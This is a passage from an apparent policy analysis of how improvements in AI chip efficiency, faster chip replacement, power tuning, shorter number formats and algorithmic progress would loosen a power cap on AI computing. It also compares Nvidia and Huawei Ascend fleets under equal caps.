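Smaller transistors have provided a steady share of the efficiency gains. The best available measure of that share is the 26% annual growth in FP32 efficiency, because it excludes gains from matrix units and shorter number formats. Epoch AI found that the number of transistors on a machine-learning chip doubled every 2.9 years, almost exactly as fast as FP32 efficiency, while clock speeds did not change significantly.

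But shrinking transistors has become harder, and according to the US Department of Energy (DOE), the efficiency gains from it have been weakening since 2005. One reason is that wires do not benefit from shrinking as transistors do, because their capacitance per millimeter hardly changes with size. Manufacturers are still making progress, though. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, to use a denser process from the manufacturer TSMC and to stack layers of logic.

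Lowering the voltage is especially valuable because the energy used per cycle depends on the square of the voltage. For decades manufacturers reduced the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, but this pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Reducing that to 0.6 would save 27% of the energy per cycle. Much lower voltages cause problems because transistors leak current when off and deliver too little when on.

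Running chips somewhat below their maximum power also makes them more efficient. In tests of three accelerators, *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) found that efficiency rises and then falls as the power limit increases, because at high limits power grows faster than clock speed.

Matrix units reduce the energy a chip spends on fetching data and decoding instructions for each calculation. In a TPU, a number enters a grid of multipliers once and passes through many of them. The TPU v2's grids were 128 by 128, and each performed 32,768 operations per clock cycle. Ironwood's grids are 256 by 256 for BF16.

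Chip designers could still remove some overhead. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is still about ten times the minimum. Removing more of the overhead would make the chip less flexible.

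Memory and packaging determine how far data has to travel. In Ho and colleagues' table of typical energy use, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. Accelerators reduce this energy use by reusing each number many times and placing stacks of memory right next to the processor.

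DOE (2023) estimates that bonding chips directly on top of each other can make the connections between them three times as efficient, and that optical links inside the package could make those connections up to ten times as efficient. Nvidia already sells network switches with such optics and claims that they cut the links' power use by a factor of five.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that peak operations per watt do not predict the energy a model uses when serving users, because most of that energy goes to moving data. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) adds that energy use also depends on how many requests a chip handles together and how long they are. In the Nvidia racks, memory bandwidth per watt has grown by about 26% a year since the H100, compared with 40% for FP8 arithmetic.

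### Why number formats cannot keep shrinking

Shorter number formats save energy because the chip moves fewer bits and needs a much smaller circuit to multiply them. With the simplest method of multiplication, the circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth of the hardware of a 16-bit one.

Actual chips have gained less than that. On average, the accelerators in Epoch AI's 2023 study were 8 times as fast with 16-bit matrix operations as with FP32, 13 times with 8-bit integers and 18 times with 4-bit integers. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore slightly more than doubled their speed. Rubin, which Nvidia designed around the short formats, is 8.75 times as fast in FP4 as in BF16.

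Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts their length by a factor of four. Another fourfold cut would leave a single bit, which can represent only two values. Four bits already allow only 16 values, and models remain accurate at that length only with techniques such as a scale factor that adjusts each small group of numbers to the right range. A move to 2 bits might bring one last large gain from shorter numbers, if developers can make models work with four values per number.

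Rubin already has a 3-bit mode, but its benefits are narrower because it saves memory and bandwidth without reducing the precision of the arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues explain that the chip stores each of a model's parameters as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, which 512 parameters share. This reduces the storage for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,094. The chip then looks up the full values and multiplies them in FP8, an 8-bit format.

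When forecasting, it helps to separate the gains due to shorter number formats from other efficiency gains. The TPUs' change from BF16 to FP8 accounts for about 9% a year over eight years. Part of Nvidia's 40% in FP8 will also be hard to repeat, because it came from Rubin devoting more silicon to short formats. Once developers have settled on 4 bits, the low end of the 30% to 50% range becomes more plausible.

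### Physical limits

The most basic limit is Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 at its peak uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, about 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

Conventional chips cannot get close to that minimum. A transistor that stores a bit with so little energy would flip at random from heat, and reliable operation probably takes 10 to 100 times more. One arithmetic operation also switches many transistors and charges the wires between them. Ho and colleagues add up these two costs:

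energy per operation = (energy per switch × transistors switched) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × wires charged × voltage²)

They estimate the lowest value each quantity could reach in a practical chip:

| Quantity | Today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10^-16 joules or more per logic gate | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Transistors switched per operation | about 15,000 (H100, 16-bit) | 30 to 3,000 (4-bit) |
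| Wire capacitance per meter | 2 × 10^-10 farads | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Wire length per transistor | about 240 nanometers | 12.5 to 190 nanometers |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The number of wires charged has the same range as the number of transistors switched. In the middle of these ranges, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the limit each time. The central result is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Following the square rule for multipliers, they divided this by 16 to convert it to 16 bits and got 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. Their summary of the paper gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

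Some of the assumptions behind this limit make it too generous. The calculation treats the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical of the whole chip, which leaves out most of the energy needed to reach memory. It also covers only the processor. According to Epoch AI, GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centers, so the other equipment would also have to become more efficient for a cap to loosen 200-fold.

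Other assumptions make the estimate too strict. It covers only digital chips that compute with electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the stored energy as heat at every switch. Reversible computing could avoid this heat loss. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes it as the only way around Landauer's limit, since a computation whose inputs can be reconstructed from its outputs does not have to erase anything. It would require very different circuits, and Ho and colleagues consider it very challenging to build into ordinary chips.

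Even reaching the central estimate would take larger improvements than the industry has planned. The 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects a voltage of 0.6 volts, no improvement in wire capacitance, and a drop in transistor spacing from 48 nanometers to 38 by 2037. If wires shorten in proportion, the energy to charge each one falls by a factor of only 1.7. Efficiency growth of 40% a year from 2022 to 2037 would require a factor of about 156, so almost all of it would have to come from charging fewer wires per operation, through better layouts, stacking and shorter formats. This gap is the best reason to expect growth to slow before efficiency reaches the physical limit.

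### Other estimates of the headroom

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of the remaining gain. It puts the floor for conventional chips at about 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), which would leave only a sevenfold gain over the H100. The article cites Ho and colleagues, but their central estimate of the limit is far lower, at 3.4 femtojoules for 16-bit operations and 0.2 for 4-bit operations. Rubin's energy use at its peak FP4 rate already works out to about 66 femtojoules per operation for the chip alone, so 100 cannot be a floor for every number format.

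*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for technologies beyond conventional digital chips, and calls this 100 to 10,000 times below today's level. It puts today's level at 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for a whole system, but an H100 server in training uses about 2.4 picojoules at the measured power and utilization given earlier. This higher baseline therefore accounts for most of the difference between the paper's improvement factor and Ho and colleagues' headroom.

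*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from the research organization Forethought, reaches a result close to Ho and colleagues'. It puts the possible gain from chip technology at about 100 times within the current paradigm, and about a million times if technology approaches Landauer's limit.

DOE has set a goal of a 1,000-fold increase in energy efficiency by 2040, with efficiency doubling every two years. This is a target for research funding, not a forecast, but the required pace of 41% a year is almost the same as the recent trend for AI chips.

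### Converting the headroom into years

The time until growth reaches a limit is ln(headroom) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth). For a headroom of 207 and growth of 40%, this is 5.33 ÷ 0.336, or about 16 years. The count starts in 2022, the year of the H100:

| Yearly growth | Headroom of 50 times | Headroom of 207 times | Headroom of 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2037 | 2042 | 2048 |
| 40% | 2034 | 2038 | 2043 |
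| 50% | 2032 | 2035 | 2039 |

Starting from Rubin gives a somewhat later date. By the same square rule, the central estimate of the limit for 8-bit operations is about 1.2 × 10^15 per joule, roughly 155 times what a Rubin chip achieves in FP8 at its highest power setting. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, it would reach that limit in about 2041.

All these dates assume that growth stays constant and then stops abruptly. Growth is more likely to slow over many years, which would delay reaching the limit but also reduce the computing that a cap allows in the meantime. An agreement that runs from 2027 to 2037 could reach the limit if the headroom is small or growth is fast. Even with the smallest headroom in the table, chips at the limit would be 50 times as efficient as the H100.

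## Allowing for chip replacement and changes in operation

A party under a cap benefits from better chips only as it replaces old ones. If it spreads its power evenly over chips up to five years old, and the best chips improve by 40% a year, its fleet averages 48% of the best chip's performance per watt. This delay lowers the computing that the cap allows, but once the mix of chip ages is stable, computing grows as fast as the efficiency of the best chips. Operators can also get more out of the chips they have, but they can make most of these gains only once. Better algorithms add more than any of this, and a power cap does not limit them directly.

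### How far a fleet trails the best chip

Let E be frontier efficiency today and g its continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly growth. For 40% a year, g is 0.336. A chip that was the best available a years ago has an efficiency of E × e^(−ga). Suppose a party retires every chip at age L and divides its power evenly among ages 0 to L. The average over those ages is

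fleet-average efficiency = (1/L) × ∫₀ᴸ E e^(−ga) da = E × (1 − e^(−gL)) / (gL)

With L = 5 and g = 0.336, gL is 1.68 and the fraction is (1 − 0.186) ÷ 1.68, or 48%. With L = 3 it is 63%.

| Retirement age | Share of frontier efficiency at 30% growth | At 40% | At 50% | Years behind the frontier (40%) | Power moved to new chips each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 78% | 73% | 69% | 0.9 | 50% |
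| 3 years | 69% | 63% | 58% | 1.4 | 33% |
| 4 years | 62% | 55% | 49% | 1.8 | 25% |
| 5 years | 56% | 48% | 43% | 2.2 | 20% |
| 7 years | 46% | 38% | 33% | 2.8 | 14% |

The fraction depends only on g and L. While both stay constant, the fleet average is a fixed share of the frontier, so it grows at the same 40% a year. Slow replacement therefore gives a cap-setter a fixed delay of one to three years but does not reduce the rate of erosion.

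### Fleets that were growing before the cap

Today's fleets are younger than an even spread of ages would imply, because they have grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing grew about fourfold a year. Dividing four by three gives a rise in fleet-average efficiency of about a third a year, close to the frontier rate. This is weak confirmation because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* derives the computing from OpenAI's power and the mix of Nvidia chips sold each year, not from an inventory of OpenAI's machines.

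In a fleet whose power triples every year, chips less than a year old draw about two thirds of the power. Weighting each age accordingly (by e^(−1.10a), since ln 3 is 1.10) puts the fleet average at 77% of the frontier. Now suppose a cap freezes the power and the party goes on retiring chips at five years. Few chips are old enough to retire at first, and then most of the fleet reaches retirement age within a single year:

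| Years after the freeze | Frontier efficiency | Computing under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.01 times |
| 2 | 2.0 times | 1.06 times |
| 3 | 2.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 3.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 5.4 times | 5.4 times |

Inspectors who reviewed this cap after two years would find that it had barely loosened, but by the end of year five it would have loosened by the full amount. They could predict the later loosening by looking at the ages of the chips as well as past computing, but not from past computing alone.

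### Why a cap shortens chip life

An operator with spare power keeps an old chip as long as its output is worth more than its electricity and upkeep, and installs new chips beside it. An operator limited by a power cap has no spare power, so every old chip uses electricity that a more efficient one could use. If efficiency grows 40% a year, replacing a three-year-old chip with new ones of the same total power yields 2.7 times the computing. The party in the table above would therefore probably not wait five years to replace its chips.

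Chip prices discourage early replacement because the buyer pays the full price of the new chips but gives up the output of the old ones. Replacing chips after one year yields a net gain of only 29% of the new chips' output, so each added unit of computing costs 3.5 times what it would cost a buyer with spare power. The multiple falls to 1.6 after three years and 1.2 after five.

Replacing chips sooner also brings diminishing returns across the whole fleet. Retiring chips after three years instead of five raises yearly purchases by two thirds and computing by 30%. Retiring them after two years instead of three raises purchases by another half and computing by 16%. A company selling AI services might stop at three or four years, but a government that sees itself in a race could replace them sooner.

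The case for retiring chips early is much stronger when the next generation is far more efficient. NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on agentic coding. If a party achieved that 30-fold gain, its GB300 racks would produce only about 3% as much as Vera Rubin racks using the same power, so it would lose little by switching them off, even if they were only a year old. At ordinary response speeds, where SemiAnalysis found a gain of about twofold, they would produce about half as much.

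Supply limits how quickly a party can act on this incentive. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) reports that AI chip production depends on scarce high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing if present trends continue. But a cap also frees supply, because the party no longer needs chips for growth. A party that had been tripling its power each year could replace its entire capped fleet in about 18 months by buying chips at the same rate as in the year before the cap. New chips also come to dominate supply quickly. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the B300, the chip in the GB300 rack, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%. Parties that depend on a supplier with limited production, as Huawei's customers do, will have to keep their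 chips longer.

Retired chips still work, so an operator can sell them to buyers outside the cap. This lowers the cost of replacement and moves the computing somewhere else. An agreement that covers power but not retired chips allows these sales.

Replacement also causes downtime, since a party at its cap has to switch off old racks before it powers new ones. Google has shortened this downtime. Jouppi and colleagues explain that a TPU v3 system was unusable until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips, but since the TPU v4, optical switches have let each block of 64 chips start work before the others are ready.

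### How newer chips changed the world's capacity for agents

The capacity of AI chips to run agents can grow much faster than the number of operations they can perform per second. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the chips sold to date could do 4.6 times as much agentic work as the chips sold by a year earlier, while their 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times, as Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The 4.6 figure comes from an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second, which Li (2026) describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

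A rough calculation separates the effect of better chips from that of more power. The agentic work the stock can do grew by a factor of 4.6 and its operations per second by 2.6, so newer chips raised the agentic work done for each operation per second by a factor of 1.8. If the average efficiency of the stock also rose by 40%, newer chips account for a factor of about 2.5 (1.8 × 1.4), or about 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and additional power accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9.

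A fixed power cap would have blocked the growth from additional power but not the growth from newer chips. A capped fleet would get the 2.5-fold gain only as it replaced its chips, and Li expects the pace of improvement to slow. Still, the 2.5-fold gain is far above the 40% central rate, which applies to arithmetic.

### Running chips below their maximum power

A chip's switching power is its energy per cycle multiplied by its clock frequency, and the energy per cycle rises with the square of the voltage. Transistors need a higher voltage to run faster. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of frequency, so the last few percent of speed require a much larger percentage increase in power.

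Other power use does not fall when the clock slows. The H100 server that Newkirk and colleagues measured drew 1.8 kilowatts when idle and 8.4 in a stress test. Treating the idle power as fixed and applying the cube rule to the rest gives these estimates:

| Clock speed | Power per server | Computing under the cap | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.4 kW | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 6.6 kW | 1.14 | 1.27 |
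| 80% | 5.2 kW | 1.30 | 1.62 |

These are upper estimates for arithmetic-heavy work, because real chips cannot keep lowering their voltage in proportion to clock speed. When memory bandwidth limits the work, a slower clock may reduce performance less than the table assumes.

Few measurements of the trade-off between power and speed are available for current chips, but the two power settings described earlier allow an estimate for Vera Rubin. The highest setting uses 20% more rack power than the efficient one and, under the cube rule, runs only about 6% faster. With the network's power included, a 100-megawatt cap would allow about 11% more computing on the efficient setting, or 130 exaFLOP/s in BF16 instead of 117.

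Some operators already limit power for other reasons. The Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center at MIT caps its processors at 150 or 250 watts, about 60% to 80% of their full power, for both training and inference. Vijay Gadepally, a senior staff member there, says in MIT Sloan's *What is power capping?* that this reduces energy use and temperatures.

Power tuning substitutes chips for electricity, so it appeals most to a party with plenty of chips and a tight cap. It helps only if inspectors measure the power actually used. If they instead multiply the number of chips by rated power, running chips slower wastes part of the allowance. Tuning yields no further gain once a fleet runs at its most efficient setting. A cap-setter who already rates new chips at that setting should not count the gain again.

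### PUE, utilization and number formats

Lower PUE loosens a cap on facility power but not a cap on IT power. A site that lowers its PUE from 1.25 to 1.1 can run 14% more equipment on the same supply. From there, even perfect cooling and power delivery would allow only another 10%, because PUE cannot fall below 1.

Utilization has more room to rise. In the H100 tests described earlier, it rose from 34% to 54% in a year on the same hardware. A party that raised its utilization from Meta's 41% to 54% would get 1.32 times as much computing from the same chips. The gain would be smaller under a metered cap, because busier chips draw more power. Utilization also starts low on each new generation of chips, so a fleet that keeps replacing its chips repeatedly loses some of this gain and then recovers it.

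Preventing failures offers a much smaller gain. Jouppi and colleagues report that goodput, the share of normal training progress that remains after errors and restarts, was 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained across several pods of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. A similar measure was 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained at a smaller scale. Eliminating every failure would have sped up the Gemini 2.5 run by only about 8%.

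Each move to a shorter number format brings a one-time gain, and only on hardware built for that format. In practice, an H100 does about 1.5 times as much work in FP8 as in BF16. Google's TPU v5p has the same peak speed in both formats, so its owners had to wait for Ironwood, which runs twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. A party that trains in FP8 or FP4 already has most of this gain.

| Change | Example | Computing under the cap | Applies to a cap on IT power? |
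|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier retirement | From 5 years to 3 | 1.30 times | Yes |
| Slower clock | 10% below maximum | up to 1.14 times | Only with metering |
| Lower PUE | From 1.25 to 1.1 | 1.14 times | No |
| Higher utilization | From 41% to 54% | up to 1.32 times | Yes |
| Shorter format | BF16 to FP8 on an H100 | about 1.5 times | Yes |

These are all one-time gains, although switching to an even shorter format or a new chip generation can make some of them available again. Excluding PUE, they multiply to about 2.9, slightly more than three years of growth at 40% a year. This is an upper bound, because the gains overlap and few parties start from the worst position on all of them. Still, these changes could make a cap much less restrictive in its first year or two, before any better chip reaches the market. Cap-setters can reduce this unexpected loosening by calculating the initial limit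 as if the party had already made the changes.

### Better algorithms

Even if a party's computing never grew, its AI systems would keep improving, because better methods and data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI calls the factor of this reduction the compute efficiency gain. Multiplying the gain by the number of operations actually used gives effective compute, which is the number of operations the old methods would have needed to reach the same capability.

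*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI found that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about three times, and Amodei guessed about four. Epoch AI studied 231 language models, and separating efficiency from scale in such data is hard because models became larger and better designed at the same time.

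Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the causes by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with combinations of each year's published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total reduction is a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year.

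Small experiments may miss innovations that help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, in which one technique saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A tight cap therefore has an extra benefit, since it keeps developers at scales where such techniques save less. This benefit gradually disappears as more efficient chips allow larger runs under the same cap.

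Matching an existing capability appears much easier than advancing the frontier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reach each capability level with the least training computing, and estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The upper figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels. Followers can also learn from stronger models, for example by training on their outputs, so this rate is weak evidence of how fast a capped leader would progress. It is relevant to a party trying to catch up using few megawatts.

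Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost to users of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper hardware contributes to that figure, so it doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone.

In the earlier example, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year under a fixed cap (threefold from algorithms and 40% from hardware), so hardware contributes only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. A constant-compute schedule would remove that quarter, and effective compute would still triple every year. The schedule would also limit the computing available for research, which developers need to test new algorithms and, increasingly, to run AI agents that do this research.

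### What OpenAI's loss record adds

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text before any later training. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

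Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

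The evaluation group METR fitted a trend to OpenAI's record of 13 models, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

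How much a power cap would have slowed this acceleration depends on how much of it came from more computing rather than better methods. OpenAI's chart doesn't separate the two, because it plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training operations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that both contributed. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing that was already available for it. A power cap would have limited the extra computing but not the research.

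The break could also be partly an artifact of how loss was measured. OpenAI used a small set of its own code, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the measurement itself produced the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that a change in how the models split text into tokens may affect the comparison.

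Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but a large gap in capability scores, at 127 and 149.

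In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the same effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at equal loss was about half as fast (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

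The result shows that a party monitoring only a rival's power use, or only the rival's pretraining loss, could miss much of the rival's progress. The result does not apply directly to a power cap, because a cap would also limit the computing for reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning.

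## Comparing Nvidia and Ascend fleets under the same cap

Under equal power caps, a party running Nvidia's Blackwell chips would have about 2.3 to 2.5 times the computing capacity of a party running Huawei's Ascend 910C. With 1 gigawatt of IT power each, the Nvidia fleet would have the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s and the Ascend fleet about 500,000. System specifications and estimates for two real sites both support this range, although the site estimates alone are consistent with ratios from about 1.4 to 5.5. The ratio is lower for work that depends mainly on memory, and much higher on paper if both parties buy the newest chips.

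### The ratio from system specifications

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into a single system of 16 racks, 12 with accelerators and four with network switches. Tom's Hardware gives its dense BF16 performance as 300 petaFLOP/s and its power draw, including networking and storage, as 559 kilowatts. The figures come from SemiAnalysis, which published them in April 2025. With 180 petaFLOP/s and 145 kilowatts for Nvidia's GB200 rack, the efficiency ratio is

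(180 ÷ 145) ÷ (300 ÷ 559) = 1.24 ÷ 0.54 = 2.3

SemiAnalysis' own article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gives higher ratios of 2.6 in the subtitle and 2.5 in the text. The text also gives CloudMatrix's power as 4.1 times that of the Nvidia rack, which would put the rack at about 136 kilowatts. A ratio of 2.6 would put it at about 129. The ratios therefore differ because of the figure used for Nvidia's power, not Huawei's performance. The 145-kilowatt figure covers the same kinds of equipment as Huawei's 559, so 2.3 is the fairest comparison. Using the 125 kilowatts for the rack alone, the ratio would be 2.7.

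Even Nvidia's 2022 hardware, the H100 server, delivers about 1.3 to 1.4 times as many BF16 operations per watt as CloudMatrix, depending on how much of the surrounding network's power is counted.

### How the ratio changes with the workload

Arithmetic is the measure on which CloudMatrix does worst. The same specifications give these figures for each megawatt:

| Resource | GB200 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
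|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 arithmetic (exaFLOP/s) | 1.24 | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| Bandwidth between chips in one system (terabits/s) | 3,575 | 1,923 | 1.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (petabytes/s) | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Memory capacity (terabytes) | 95 | 88 | 1.1 |
| Bandwidth between systems (terabits/s) | 199 | 275 | 0.7 |

For a cap meant to slow training, the ratio to start from is 2.3. For writing answers, which memory bandwidth usually limits, it is about 1.8. The two systems have almost equal memory capacity per megawatt, which matters when an operator wants to hold a very large model or the stored conversations of many users. CloudMatrix has more bandwidth per megawatt for linking one system to the next.

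Under an equal cap, a party using Ascend chips would therefore be at a greater disadvantage in training new models than in running the ones it has. Negotiators who quote a single ratio should say whether it applies to training or to running models, since the other side can quote a different ratio from the same specifications.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity and power of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. Starting from satellite images, Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around each building, estimated how much heat those units could remove, and inferred how much IT equipment the buildings could run. Four buildings have dense cooling and together could support 286 megawatts. Another zone has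 nearly identical buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so they excluded it as unlikely to house powerful AI chips.

The images also helped show which buildings were running. One showed what looked like condensed water vapor above a cooling tower, and others showed colored ghosting around the fans, a sign the blades were moving. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to start by December.

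They estimated the number of chips inside from Huawei's sales over time, assuming four months between sale and deployment. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Counting a 910C as 0.76 of an H100, they estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The right power figure to divide by for these chips is 170 megawatts. The cooling could support 286 megawatts with every rack in use, but reported rack occupancy for the area is about 76%. Adjusting for occupancy, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts for the three operating buildings and 216 once the fourth opens. Dividing by 286 would make Ascend chips look far less efficient than they are and raise the Nvidia-to-Ascend efficiency ratio above 4.

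For comparison, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts of IT power at SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee:

Colossus 2: 1,112,000 ÷ 946 = 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt

Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 = 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt

1,175 ÷ 476 = 2.5

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing as Horinger on 5.6 times the power. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the gap comes from power and one third from efficiency. If both had the same power cap and used all of it, only the efficiency gap would remain.

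The Colossus 2 figures are more reliable because SpaceX disclosed chip counts and power in a stock-market filing. The company reported about 110,000 GB200 processors using 210 megawatts, a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s using 220 megawatts, and an expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s using over 400 megawatts. Epoch AI treats these figures as the power of the GPU servers and adds about 14% for other IT equipment. Across all three, that comes to 2.15 kilowatts per chip, close to the 2.0 implied by the GB200 rack's 145 kilowatts.

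### How much the site comparison can prove

If the 170-megawatt figure for Horinger's power and the Colossus 2 figures are exact, the interval for Horinger's computing gives an efficiency ratio between 1.4 and 5.5. But according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), only about 80% of the IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors in Horinger's power and computing estimates are independent, the range widens to about 1.2 to 6.2.

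The two errors are probably correlated. The chip count starts from the number of racks that the buildings' power can support, so overestimating the power also means overestimating the chips, and the error largely cancels in the division. This makes the range for the ratio narrower than 1.2 to 6.2, but it also makes the comparison a weaker check on the specifications. Horinger's 113,000 chips work out to 1.50 kilowatts each, against 1.46 in CloudMatrix, but if the number of chips per rack was estimated using a figure like CloudMatrix's, the result would be a similar efficiency anyway.

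The site data are therefore consistent with a ratio of 2.3 but don't confirm it. Testing it would require metered power and a chip inventory from the same Ascend site. Inspectors would have the meter readings under a cap, and a negotiator who expects to argue over the ratio has good reason to ask for the inventory too.

### The Ascend 950

Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor die. The 950PR is for processing prompts and has cheaper, slower memory. The 950DT suits generating answers because it has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 2.5 times as much as the 950PR. According to Epoch AI, the 950DT performs about 1 petaFLOP/s in FP8, half as much as an H100.

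TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a report that puts the Atlas 350, an accelerator card with a 950PR, at 600 watts. The card's peak FP8 speed is 804 trillion operations per second, which works out to 1.3 trillion per watt. An H100 chip delivers 2.8 trillion per watt and a GB200 chip 4.2 trillion. Compared chip to chip, the H100 is therefore 2.1 times as efficient as the 950PR, and the GB200 is 3.1 times as efficient.

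Measurements of actual power are scarce. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested a 950PR that reported 203 watts with no process running, about a third of the card's rating. An idle H100 server draws about 225 watts per chip, including the host processors and fans, and each H100 has about 2.5 times the 950PR's peak FP8 throughput. One reading from one card is not conclusive, but if it is typical, idle Ascends would use a substantial part of a metered cap.

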